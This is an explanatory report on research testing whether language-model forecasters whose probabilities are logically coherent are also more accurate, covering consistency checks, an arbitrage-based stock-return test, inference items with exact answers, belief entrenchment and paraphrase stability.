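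The 0.92 correlation for COND needs a further correction because it is the highest of forty single-check correlations, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be partly luck. If all forty true correlations were zero, the largest observed one would still typically be between 0.5 and 0.6. A standard correction for forty results is to use a 99.875% confidence interval for each instead of a 95% one. This widens the interval for COND to between 0.55 and 0.99, and with nine independent models the lower end drops to about 0.27. Luck may therefore have inflated the correlation, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. COND's other three correlations, 0.87, 0.71 and 0.69, also make pure luck implausible.

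In the abstract on the conference website, Paleka and colleagues write that their metrics "correlate strongly" with Brier scores. The abstracts of the published paper and of the preprint dated January 2025 omit "strongly", though a heading in the results still uses it. "Correlate" describes the table better. "Strongly" fits COND, CONDCOND and the combined frequentist score on market questions, but not the combined arbitrage score on news questions, whose interval includes zero.

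The researchers call their selection of forecasters "quite limited" and do not promise that the pattern will hold for later models. They also accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. All the models date from 2024, come from three companies, and answered without search tools. The researchers had wanted to include a forecasting system that retrieves news articles, but the news service had shut down the interface the system used.

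More recent training data improve a model's Brier score, but there is no obvious reason why they should make its answers more consistent with each other. Differences in training cutoff would therefore also make the correlation between coherence and Brier accuracy weaker than it would be among models with the same cutoff.

### Why the checks differ so much

The researchers argue that "Bayesian" checks, which involve conditional probabilities, are the best proxies for accuracy. COND and CONDCOND fit this explanation, but two other checks do not. EXPEVIDENCE also uses conditional probabilities, but its correlations on news questions are −0.11 and 0.06. The BUT check contains no conditional question, yet its correlations on news questions are 0.63 and 0.77.

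Grouping the checks by whether a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass them fits the news questions better. The three checks that such a forecaster fails, BUT, COND and CONDCOND, have an average correlation with Brier scores of about 0.70 on the arbitrage metric and 0.72 on the frequentist metric. The seven that it passes average 0.03 and 0.13, and most of that remaining correlation comes from AND.

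One possible reason is that these three checks detect hedging, though the paper does not propose or test this interpretation. No real forecaster answers 50% to everything, but many may move their answers partway towards 50%. Suppose a forecaster has a coherent view of two events, A and B, but moves each probability halfway to 50% before reporting it.

| Question | Coherent view | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
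| A | 10% | 30% |
| not A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 24% | 37% |
| A and B | 4% | 27% |
| A or B | 30% | 40% |
| B without A | 20% | 35% |
| B, given A | 40% | 45% |

The hedged answers pass most of the checks:

- NEGATION holds, because 30% and 70% add up to 100%.
- ANDOR holds, because 30% + 37% and 40% + 27% are both 67%.
- AND, OR and CONSEQUENCE hold, because hedging keeps the answers in the same order and leaves them within the required bounds.
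- EXPEVIDENCE very nearly holds. The hedged conditional forecasts imply 30.6% for A, and the forecaster says 30%.
- BUT fails badly, because "A or B" gets 40% while its two parts get 30% + 35% = 65%.
- COND fails too, because 30% × 45% is 13.5% and the forecaster gives 27%. On the arbitrage metric that scores 0.029, nearly three times the threshold for failure.

Hedging, or pulling every probability towards 50%, shifts both sides of the ANDOR equation equally because each side has two probabilities. BUT has one probability on the left and two on the right, so hedging shifts the two sides by different amounts. COND and CONDCOND multiply probabilities, and multiplying hedged probabilities generally gives a different result from hedging their product.

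Hedging of this kind worsens the expected Brier score. If the true chance of A is 10%, moving the forecast from 10% to 30% adds 0.2² = 0.04. Exaggeration also shows up on these checks. Suppose a forecaster's coherent forecasts are 40% for A, 20% for "B without A" and 60% for "A or B". If the forecaster multiplies each one's distance from 50% by 1.5, the reported forecasts become 35%, 5% and 65%. The first two now add up to 40%, but BUT requires them to add up to 65%. So these three checks detect probabilities that are stretched or squeezed, both of which worsen the Brier score, while the other checks miss the distortion almost entirely.

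The paper's detailed results for two forecasters somewhat support this reading. The table shows average arbitrage scores on news questions for GPT-4o-mini with the basic prompt, o1-mini with the chain-of-thought prompt, and, for comparison, a forecaster that always answers 50%.

| Check | Always 50% | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUT | 0.170 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| COND | 0.069 | 0.062 | 0.07 |
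| CONDCOND | 0.185 | 0.084 | 0.04 |
| NEGATION | 0 | 0.036 | 0.08 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0 | 0.013 | 0.06 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| ANDOR | 0 | 0.017 | 0.07 |
| AND | 0 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| OR | 0 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

BUT, COND and CONDCOND account for two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's total, and it fails COND on 88% of tuples. It seems to hedge moderately. The same three checks account for only about 37% of o1-mini's total. The violations by o1-mini are spread over all ten checks, including PARAPHRASE, which it fails on 53% of tuples, compared with 27% for GPT-4o-mini. This looks more like random variation between answers. A combined score adds these two faults together, though they probably affect accuracy by different amounts.

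Random variation may also explain why NEGATION and PARAPHRASE predict Brier scores so poorly on news questions. The arbitrage metric penalizes the same difference more heavily near 0% and 100%, so two paraphrases that get answers ten points apart score 0.010 at 45% and 55% but 0.030 at 5% and 15%. A forecaster that correctly gives unlikely events low probabilities can therefore look less coherent than an uninformed one that stays near 50%. On a set of questions where many events are very unlikely, that would weaken the correlation or even reverse it.

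AND does not fit this account. A hedger passes it, yet its correlations are 0.54 and 0.71 on news questions, and it does well on market questions too. A forecaster can fail AND by giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, which may show that it has not understood the combined question. But that would not explain why OR, the mirror image of AND, has the lowest correlations on market questions and negative ones on news questions. The market results are also less clear-cut, since NEGATION and PARAPHRASE have correlations of about 0.6 there.

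Anyone could test the hedging explanation with the forecasts that Paleka and colleagues released. The test is whether the average distance of a forecaster's answers from 50% predicts its Brier score as well as COND does. If it does, the conditional checks would be useful mainly as an indirect measure of boldness, and a forecaster could improve its score on them by becoming bolder without learning anything new.

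### Why the two metrics disagree

The arbitrage and frequentist metrics score the same tuples, so large differences between their correlations are surprising. The largest are on market questions, where EXPEVIDENCE and BUT both have a correlation of 0.20 on the arbitrage metric but 0.77 and 0.67, respectively, on the frequentist metric.

The most likely cause is that the two metrics weigh large violations differently. For small violations of NEGATION and PARAPHRASE, the arbitrage score is about half the square of the frequentist score. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% on a NEGATION pair score 0.143 on the frequentist metric and 0.010, half of 0.143², on the arbitrage metric. The other checks behave similarly, though the match is looser for those with conditional questions. A worse violation gets a worse score with or without squaring, but squaring can change an average a lot because a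 few extreme tuples can outweigh all the others.

One forecaster might score 0.20 on the frequentist metric for each of ten tuples, while another scores 0.05 on nine tuples and 1.00 on the tenth.

| | Average frequentist score | Average arbitrage score (half the square) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moderate violations | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Nine small ones and one extreme | 0.145 | 0.051 |

The second forecaster is more coherent on the frequentist metric but less coherent on the arbitrage metric. With only 14 forecasters, a few reversals like this are enough to lower a correlation from 0.77 to 0.20.

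Extreme tuples may not be rare. A forecaster that gives 1% to one wording of a question and 50% to another has an arbitrage score of 0.51 on that pair, more than fifty times the threshold for failure. A model can do this by misreading a long resolution criterion once. o1-preview was tested on 50 tuples per check, so one such tuple adds about 0.01 to its average. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini's average for EXPEVIDENCE on news questions is 0.015. A misreading is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is on the questions it reads correctly, so a metric that gives it so much weight will track accuracy less well.

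The rest of the correlation table shows a similar pattern. The frequentist metric has the higher correlation in 15 of the 20 comparisons for single checks and in both comparisons for the combined scores. But this explanation is also an inference from the formulas and the summary numbers. Alternatively, the arbitrage scores for EXPEVIDENCE and BUT may contain numerical errors, since neither has a closed formula. That seems less likely, because AND and CONDCOND also lack closed formulas, and the two metrics nearly agree on them. Comparing each forecaster's median violation instead of the average would show which explanation is right, because a handful of extreme tuples has little effect on a median.

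EXPEVIDENCE's correlation depends more on the choice of questions than on the choice of metric. Even on the frequentist metric, it drops from 0.77 on market questions to 0.06 on news questions. COND and CONDCOND are the only checks with a correlation of at least 0.69 in all four columns, so they are the natural candidates to test on other forecasters and other questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues later warned in general terms that results from forecasting evaluations are hard to extrapolate to real-world forecasting. That caution also applies to these correlations, which come from four months of questions from 2024.

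## The 2026 test on stock returns: fifteen models

The 2024 correlations come from nine models and four months of questions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago asked fifteen newer models about the next day's return on a stock. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

### Fourteen questions about one day

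Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between 15 August and 23 December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, the prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns with their real dates but not the company's name. It gave each return in standard deviations, a measure of how much the stock's returns typically vary. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: a drop of more than one standard deviation, a smaller drop, a rise of less than one standard deviation, or a larger rise.

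Four ranges combine to form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. The models gave each event a probability to four decimal places. Every question went to a separate session, so no answer could influence another. The logical relations between the events are exact, so this test avoids the faulty question sets that Paleka and colleagues had to filter out.

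The study compares the models on 1,400 questions each. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, answered each question five times, and the other fourteen models answered each once. The follow-up experiments all used GPT-OSS-120B, so it produced about 95% of the study's 365,100 answers.

### Guaranteed profit as a distance

Paleka and colleagues tested one rule at a time. Andrews and Sarkar instead test all 14 answers together, with a linear program (a calculation that finds the best value of a quantity under linear limits). It finds the bets that earn a trader the largest profit whatever happens:

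profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the forecaster's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i includes outcome j and 0 if not. A negative bᵢ is a bet against the event. Prices stay fixed, and the limit on the total stake keeps the profit finite. A forecaster that gives 60% to both A and not-A loses 0.1 per unit staked on this measure but scores 0.041 on the arbitrage metric, so the two studies' scores are not on the same scale.

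The paper gives an example of unusually incoherent answers. The model gave 40.00% to a small drop, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "a small drop or a small rise", although the first two add up to only 78.33%. The trader bets a third of the stake on each of the two single ranges and a third against the combined one.

| Next day's return | Bet on small drop | Bet on small rise | Bet against either | Total (rounded) |
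|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drop | +0.2000 | −0.1278 | −0.0611 | 0.011 |
| Small rise | −0.1333 | +0.2056 | −0.0611 | 0.011 |
| Anything else | −0.1333 | −0.1278 | +0.2722 | 0.011 |

The same 0.011 is the smallest change that makes the answers coherent. Raising the probabilities of the two single ranges by 1.11 points each and lowering that of the combined range by 1.11 points gives 41.11%, 39.44% and 80.56%. The first two then sum to the third, apart from rounding.

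The guaranteed profit always equals this distance. Suppose an opponent picks a coherent set of probabilities and the trader then bets against the forecaster. The trader does best by putting the whole stake on the event where the opponent's and forecaster's probabilities differ most, so the average gain equals that largest gap. The opponent therefore picks the coherent set whose largest gap is smallest. By the minimax theorem, the trader can guarantee the same amount by moving first.

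The three probabilities in the example equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model was given 60 past returns, so it probably counted how many fell in each range and miscounted by two. If so, some of the incoherence in this test comes from counting errors, which would also make a model's forecasts less accurate.

### The result and its margin of error

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, 0.002067, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994. Rounding to four decimal places could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, far less than even the lowest average. Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

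Andrews and Sarkar measured the agreement between the two scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' positions in each ranking instead of their scores. The correlation was 0.9143, so a typical model's positions in the two rankings differ by about two places out of fifteen.

The paper gives no margin of error for the correlation. The method applied to the 2024 figures gives a range of about 0.75 to 0.97 if all fifteen models count as independent. But five are Claude models and five are from OpenAI, and counting each of the seven developers only once widens the range to about 0.5 to 0.99. The correlation is therefore very probably positive and substantial. Neither range accounts for chance effects from the 50 dates, which were the same for all the models.

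The coherence ranking is much more certain than the accuracy ranking. Of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could tell 101 apart on coherence but only 32 on Brier score. Coherence is useful for choosing a forecaster because it separates models with far fewer questions. But the other 73 pairs show no clear difference in accuracy, so the test cannot confirm that the more coherent model in each of those pairs is the better forecaster.

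### How little skill the questions allow

Nobody can predict the next day's stock return well, so accuracy on these questions depends mostly on knowing how large daily moves tend to be. A few artificial forecasters show how narrow the range of scores was. For any coherent forecaster, the Brier score on these 14 events equals 2/7 of the sum of squared errors on the four single ranges.

| Forecaster | Guaranteed profit | Brier score |
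|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 25% for each range | 0 | 0.214 |
| A normal curve (16%, 34%, 34%, 16%) | 0 | about 0.205 if returns follow the curve |
| The fifteen models | 0.002 to 0.199 | 0.197 to 0.216 |

Giving 25% to each range requires no knowledge of stocks and scores 0.214 whatever happens, which beats the least accurate model. Daily returns usually cluster more tightly around zero than a normal curve implies, which would lower the normal curve's score further. The best model therefore probably did about as well as a simple table of typical daily moves.

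The 25% forecaster would also have ranked first on coherence and close to last on accuracy. If only one of the fifteen models were less accurate than this forecaster, adding it to the test would cut the rank correlation from 0.91 to about 0.6. None of the fifteen models was perfectly coherent, so none behaved like the 25% forecaster. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a companion paper on the theory, also warns that coherence alone does not make a model's beliefs sensible.

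Overconfidence can also produce coherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses the same profit measure and reports that a model with 7 billion parameters had almost zero incoherence while giving near-certain answers to most questions. It is a single-author preprint and deserves limited weight. The stock test can rule out the same problem. A forecaster certain of one range scores 0 when it is right and 8/14, or 0.571, when it is wrong, so it would have to pick the right range on about two thirds of days to match the best model's 0.1966.

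### Which models could have seen the outcomes

Andrews and Sarkar started their sample on 15 August 2025, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, to ensure that the model's training data could not include the returns. They warn that the training data of several other models could include them.

| Model | Training data end |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | January 2026 |
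| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 |

These dates come from Google's page *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Anthropic's pages *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and *Claude Opus 5*, and OpenAI's pages *GPT-5.6 Sol* and *GPT-5.6 Luna*. At least seven of the fifteen models therefore had training data that extended past the end of the sample. GPT-5.6 Terra is probably an eighth, since it belongs to the same family as Sol and Luna.

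As Andrews and Sarkar note, a model that had memorised the outcomes would have zero incoherence, so leakage could inflate the correlation.

Hiding the company's name makes recall harder but does not prevent it, because the prompt showed the real dates, and a model could recall from the date alone whether the whole market rose or fell that day. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), every model forecast higher economic growth from May 2021 statistics when the prompt showed the real date than when it showed a fake one. The models also could not reliably follow an instruction to ignore later information. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the stock rose or fell. The model's answers predicted the actual returns for dates within its training data, but it almost always declined to pick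 a direction for dates after its cutoff.

No model in the stock test can have remembered much about the outcomes, because its Brier score would then have been far below 0.1966. But the models' scores are so close that even a little leakage can change their ranking. If a model's forecasts move just 2.5% of the way towards the true outcomes, a Brier score of 0.200 falls to 0.190, and that drop is half the gap between the best and worst models.

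The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, cannot have seen the outcomes, so leakage does not explain the top of the coherence ranking. Andrews and Sarkar do not report the correlation for the uncontaminated models alone. That would be the obvious check, though an imprecise one with only seven or eight models.

### How much of the accuracy gap is incoherence itself

Some of the correlation follows from arithmetic, because the test computes the coherence and Brier scores from the same 14 answers, and an incoherent set of answers always has a worse Brier score than the same set adjusted to be coherent.

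For Mistral Small 3.2, this direct effect is at least 2 × 0.199² / 14, or about 0.006 per question, which is 30% of the gap between the best and worst models. The minimum would be half that if only one of the 14 probabilities had to change. But in the trader's best set of bets, no single bet takes more than half the stake, because any money beyond half adds nothing to the guaranteed profit. The squared changes must therefore add up to at least 2 × 0.199².

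The true share could be much larger, although the changes needed must be smaller than 0.199 on most events. A forecaster that reached a profit of 0.199 only by pulling every answer towards 50% would have a Brier score of about 0.23, worse than any of the fifteen models. But intermediate-sized errors could still explain the whole gap between Mistral Small 3.2 and the best model.

The averages in the paper are not enough to settle the question. Anyone with the individual answers could repair each set of them, recompute the Brier scores and see how much of the 0.91 remains. The part that disappeared would still help someone choose between unrepaired forecasters, but it would not be evidence that coherent models know more about stocks.

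### The same model, asked differently

Andrews and Sarkar also varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 events.

| Change to the prompt | Incoherence compared with the standard prompt |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one query | almost zero |
| Each event together with its opposite | lower |
| Pairs of events that do not contain one another | higher |
| Counts of past returns in each range | lower |
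| Instructions to count past returns, then apply judgment | much higher |
| The company's name | slightly higher |
| The company's name and a news headline | much higher |
| Average of five answers | slightly lower |
| An irrelevant remark | up to about ten times higher |

When the model sees all 14 events at once, it can choose four probabilities that add up to 100% and calculate the rest. This takes no knowledge of stocks, so a coherence score from this format would be weak evidence of accuracy. Separate sessions make the test informative, and they also resemble ordinary use, where different people ask related questions in unconnected conversations.

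Repetition barely helped because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times on 95% of the questions. Its incoherence is therefore mostly systematic. Whether this holds for the other fourteen models is unknown, because they answered each question only once.

The irrelevant remarks were short notes from the person asking, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from an optimistic note and from one where the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed a probability of 70%.

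A slight pull towards 70% would be enough to explain a tenfold increase in profit. If the model starts with coherent answers and moves each one 5% of the way to 70%, its probabilities for the four single ranges add up to 109%. A trader who bets a quarter of the stake against each range is then sure to gain about 0.022, more than ten times the model's usual 0.002. If the original answers were well calibrated, the same shift would worsen the Brier score by only about 0.0002. Coherence scores can therefore change a lot for reasons that hardly affect accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar report profits but no Brier scores for these variations, so their results don't show how accuracy changed.

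Adding events to the set can raise the profit but never lower it, so scores can be compared only when they use the same set. GPT-OSS-120B was also less coherent on questions that linked two stocks or two days. To check whether this was just an effect of asking more questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of equal size, and closely linked events still produced more incoherence.

A coherence score therefore describes a model together with a prompt, a set of events and a way of grouping them. Scores across the fifteen models span a hundredfold range, so a tenfold change in one model's score could move it past several others. The ranking would stay the same if every model reacted to a change of prompt in the same way, but Andrews and Sarkar tried the variations only on GPT-OSS-120B. They state that they have not shown that the ranking holds when the way of asking changes.

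## Does incoherence show which answers of one model are wrong?

The correlations in the 2024 and 2026 tests compare forecasters with one another, but someone who relies on one forecaster needs to know which of its answers to distrust. Comparing the answers of a single model holds its capability and training data fixed, so neither can explain a link between incoherence and error. The questions still differ in difficulty, however, which could by itself make the model's largest coherence violations fall on its worst answers. A model that knows little about an obscure regional election will probably forecast it badly and will probably also change its forecast when someone rephrases the question.

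Real outcomes are a poor measure of the error in a single answer. If an event with a true chance of 30% happens, a perfect forecast of 30% still has a squared error of 0.49. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) avoided this problem by writing questions whose exact probabilities can be calculated from known numbers.

### Testing models on a hidden cause

One item is about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt gives a base rate of 30%, three news sources' reports on the closure, and each source's past record. It also gives the accuracy of careful sources (85%) and careless ones (55%), but not which sources are careful. The model answers related questions in separate sessions, and each question has a correct answer.

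| Question | Exact probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 30.7% |
| Is the Vigoum Gazette a careful source? | 25.8% |
| Is it a careless source? | 74.2% |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 11.4% |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 37.4% |

The law of total probability links these answers, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. This is the EXPEVIDENCE rule from the ten checks, with the Gazette's reliability as the evidence.

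Potash measures incoherence as the gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and the answer that its other four probabilities imply. Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. If the direct answer is 40% and the other answers imply 30.7%, the gap is about 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

In other items, the model has to diagnose a machine fault from an inspection log or judge a claim made up of several linked sub-claims. Some items give every probability as a number, while others use only words such as "usually". Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which gave 130 gaps per model.

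A gap can come from random variation or from a real conflict between judgments. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Gaps of +0.5, 0 and −0.5 average to zero, which suggests noise, while a gap of +0.3 in every wording suggests a persistent conflict. To estimate persistent incoherence, Potash squares each item's average gap and subtracts a third of the variance between wordings, because that much noise remains in an average of three wordings.

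GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM (with an interval that reaches zero) and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's. The persistent gaps differed in size and direction from item to item, so a fixed correction would not remove them either.

### Larger gaps come with larger errors

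Within every model, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth. In the table, error is the distance in log-odds between the direct answer and the exact probability. The last column is calculated from Potash's averages.

| Model | Rank correlation of gap and error | Error when gap is at most 0.1 | Error when gap is above 0.5 | Gaps above 0.5 (of 130) | Share of the model's total error in those answers |
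|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 | 44% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 | 44% |

Answers with gaps above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of coherent ones. All seven correlations are clearly above zero, although their intervals are probably a little too narrow because the gaps aren't all independent. Of the 130 gaps, 80 come from items with linked sub-claims, and each of these items has two gaps that share one direct answer.

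A large gap is most useful as a warning sign for the weaker models. The quarter of Claude Haiku 5.5's answers with the largest gaps account for 44% of its total error. The same gap threshold picks out two of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, which account for 3% of its error. Nearly all of Sol's error is in answers that agree with one another closely enough to fall below the threshold.

Across the seven models, average gap and average error have a rank correlation of about 0.85 if Gemini and GLM count as tied. Gemini's gap is slightly smaller than GLM's (0.255 against 0.260), and ranking them in that order lowers the correlation to 0.79. For seven independent models, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. Ranking by persistent incoherence instead of average gap gives a correlation of 0.68, with an interval that includes zero. Seven models are too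 few to show which measure works better or how strong the link is.

### How much of the link is built in

Potash points out that part of the correlation is mechanical. The direct answer and the implied answer both aim at the same true probability, so by the triangle inequality

gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the implied answer

A gap of 0.5 therefore means that at least one of the two errors is 0.25 or more. A small gap does not imply small errors, since both answers can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

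This would produce a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer if the two errors were independent, equally large on average and normally distributed, which is close to what Potash found. But the gaps would then be about 1.4 times as large as the errors, and in all seven models they are smaller. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap is 0.08 and its average error is 0.34. Its two estimates must mostly share the same error, as they would if the model took "usually" to mean 90% throughout when the hidden number was 75%. The mechanical link is much weaker in that case, so something else must explain most of GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation of 0.62.

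Shared errors are also common on real forecasting questions. Removing every inconsistency from the GPT-5.1 forecaster in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* lowered its Brier score by only 2.8%.

Difficulty is the most likely explanation for the rest. Averaged over the models, the error of the direct answer was 0.09 on items that state every number and 0.69 on items that use words. On the linked claims, replacing numbers with words also raised the average gap, from 0.012 to 0.164 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 0.376 to 0.798 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

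Of the 130 gaps, 50 come from items with numbers and 80 from items with words. If every item with words ranked above every item with numbers on both gap and error, and gap and error were unrelated within each group, the rank correlation over all 130 would still be 0.71, higher than any that Potash found. Differences between the two groups could therefore account for the whole result, although in real data the groups surely overlap.

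If difficulty explains the link, a large gap is still a useful warning, because it marks the answers most likely to be wrong. But a user could get much of the same warning more easily by noticing that the prompt contains no numbers. To find out whether incoherence adds anything beyond difficulty, researchers need to hold the question fixed. Potash did this when studying the length of the models' reasoning, and found that answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent than answers to the other wordings of the same question. Comparing the error of the direct answer across the three wordings would show whether the wording with the largest gap also has the largest error.

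### Which of the two answers to change

When the direct and implied answers are far apart, the direct one is usually less accurate for some models and the implied one for others. Where the gap was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50% for Grok and GLM, 38% for DeepSeek and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Users would need questions with known answers to learn which answer is usually more accurate for their model.

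Sometimes the gap exposes a clear mistake. One item lists 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. The older line's batteries kept their capacity better under slow charging and made up most of the slow-charged group. The question was how likely a random battery from the 300 would be to keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which is the success rate among the batteries that were charged slowly. Its answers about each line were all correct and implied 60.5%, the true figure. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Here the implied answer was right, although DeepSeek's implied answers are usually worse than its direct ones.

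These items are more like inference exercises than forecasts of world events. Potash's paper has a single author and uses one answer per prompt for most items. For items that use words such as "usually", the error also depends on whether a model takes the word to mean the hidden number.

### Predictable changes of mind

The same law of total probability applies to a forecast that changes as the forecaster reasons. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and is about to read a news report. If the report is equally likely to move the forecast to 80% or to 40%, the average is still 60%. If the forecaster expected to end up at 70% on average, its forecast should already be 70%. Statisticians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value.

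He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this rule to test how language models reason. For a set of questions, they fitted the line

change in forecast = a + M × starting forecast

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. A rational forecaster has an expected score of zero. For example, if forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% change by −3, −1, +1 and +3 points, M is 0.10. The positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

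The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, and GPT-4o read the text and gave a probability after each step. The averages below are calculated from the six models' results for step-by-step reasoning.

| Instruction to the model | Average Martingale Score on forecasting questions |
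|---|---|
| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.018 |
| None | 0.031 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 |

All 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive, and 15 were statistically significant. In debates, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was significant. Entrenchment was worse outside forecasting, with average scores of 0.086 on decisions about whether to accept academic papers and 0.103 on contested opinions from an online forum, compared with 0.037 on forecasting questions.

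These small scores apply to each reasoning step, so their effects can add up. If a score of 0.04 held for ten steps and pushed forecasts away from 50%, a forecast that started at 80% would end at about 94%. If the true probability were 80%, this shift would raise the expected Brier score by about 0.02.

Set-ups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. A set-up here is one model with one instruction and one way of reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero went with a Brier score just under 0.25, and a score of 0.04 went with one above 0.25. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, so none of these forecasters was very accurate. He and colleagues describe the link as causal, but they found it by comparing set-ups, with statistical controls for factors such as the model and the instruction. They found no such link for the decisions on academic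 papers, and they attribute this to noise in the decisions.

The Martingale Score describes a whole set of forecasts, so it cannot identify which ones are wrong. It also depends on GPT-4o's judgment, because GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, not the probability that the model held. If a model settled on its answer at once but GPT-4o's ratings moved toward that answer gradually, the score would be positive even though the model's view had never changed. Random errors in GPT-4o's first rating would lower the score, because a first rating that is too high makes the next change look too low. Two people who rated about 20 questions each agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they too were rating the text, not the model's own probability.

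### Answers that are consistent and wrong

Earlier research found almost no link between consistency and accuracy. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) collected nearly 4,000 paraphrases of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods. For OPT-2.7B, a small model, the rank correlations between six measures of consistency and two of accuracy ranged from −0.25 to 0.11. Paleka and colleagues cite a similar result from *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, in which Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested eight models, the largest being text-davinci-003.

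These null results are weaker evidence than they appear. The accuracy measures compared the wording of each answer with reference answers, and in the 2022 paper they had a correlation of only 0.48 with each other. Such noisy measures pull any correlation towards zero. The models were also weak. The strongest, text-davinci-003, was more consistent on its accurate answers than on all its answers (60.4 against 53.9 on one measure), while OPT-6.7B was less consistent on its accurate answers (19.7 against 24.4).

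Later work with stronger models found that stable answers were more often right on most benchmarks. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, asked 16 models the same questions in different ways. They paraphrased the questions and also put an irrelevant sentence first, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over the models, where chance is 0.50.

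| Benchmark | Paraphrases | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Asking the models how confident they were did no better than chance (0.49 to 0.54). Within the Llama and Mistral families, stability generally tracked accuracy more closely in larger models, which fits the difference between text-davinci-003 and the small OPT models.

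In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that paraphrasing changed overall accuracy only modestly. But models often switched between right and wrong answers on individual questions, at rates that reached more than 23%, so overall accuracy is little help in identifying which answers depend on the wording.

These benchmarks are an easier test than forecasting. A factual question has one right answer, so if two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but forecasts of 35% and 45% for the same event can both be close to the truth. A similar test on forecasts would therefore probably give lower figures.

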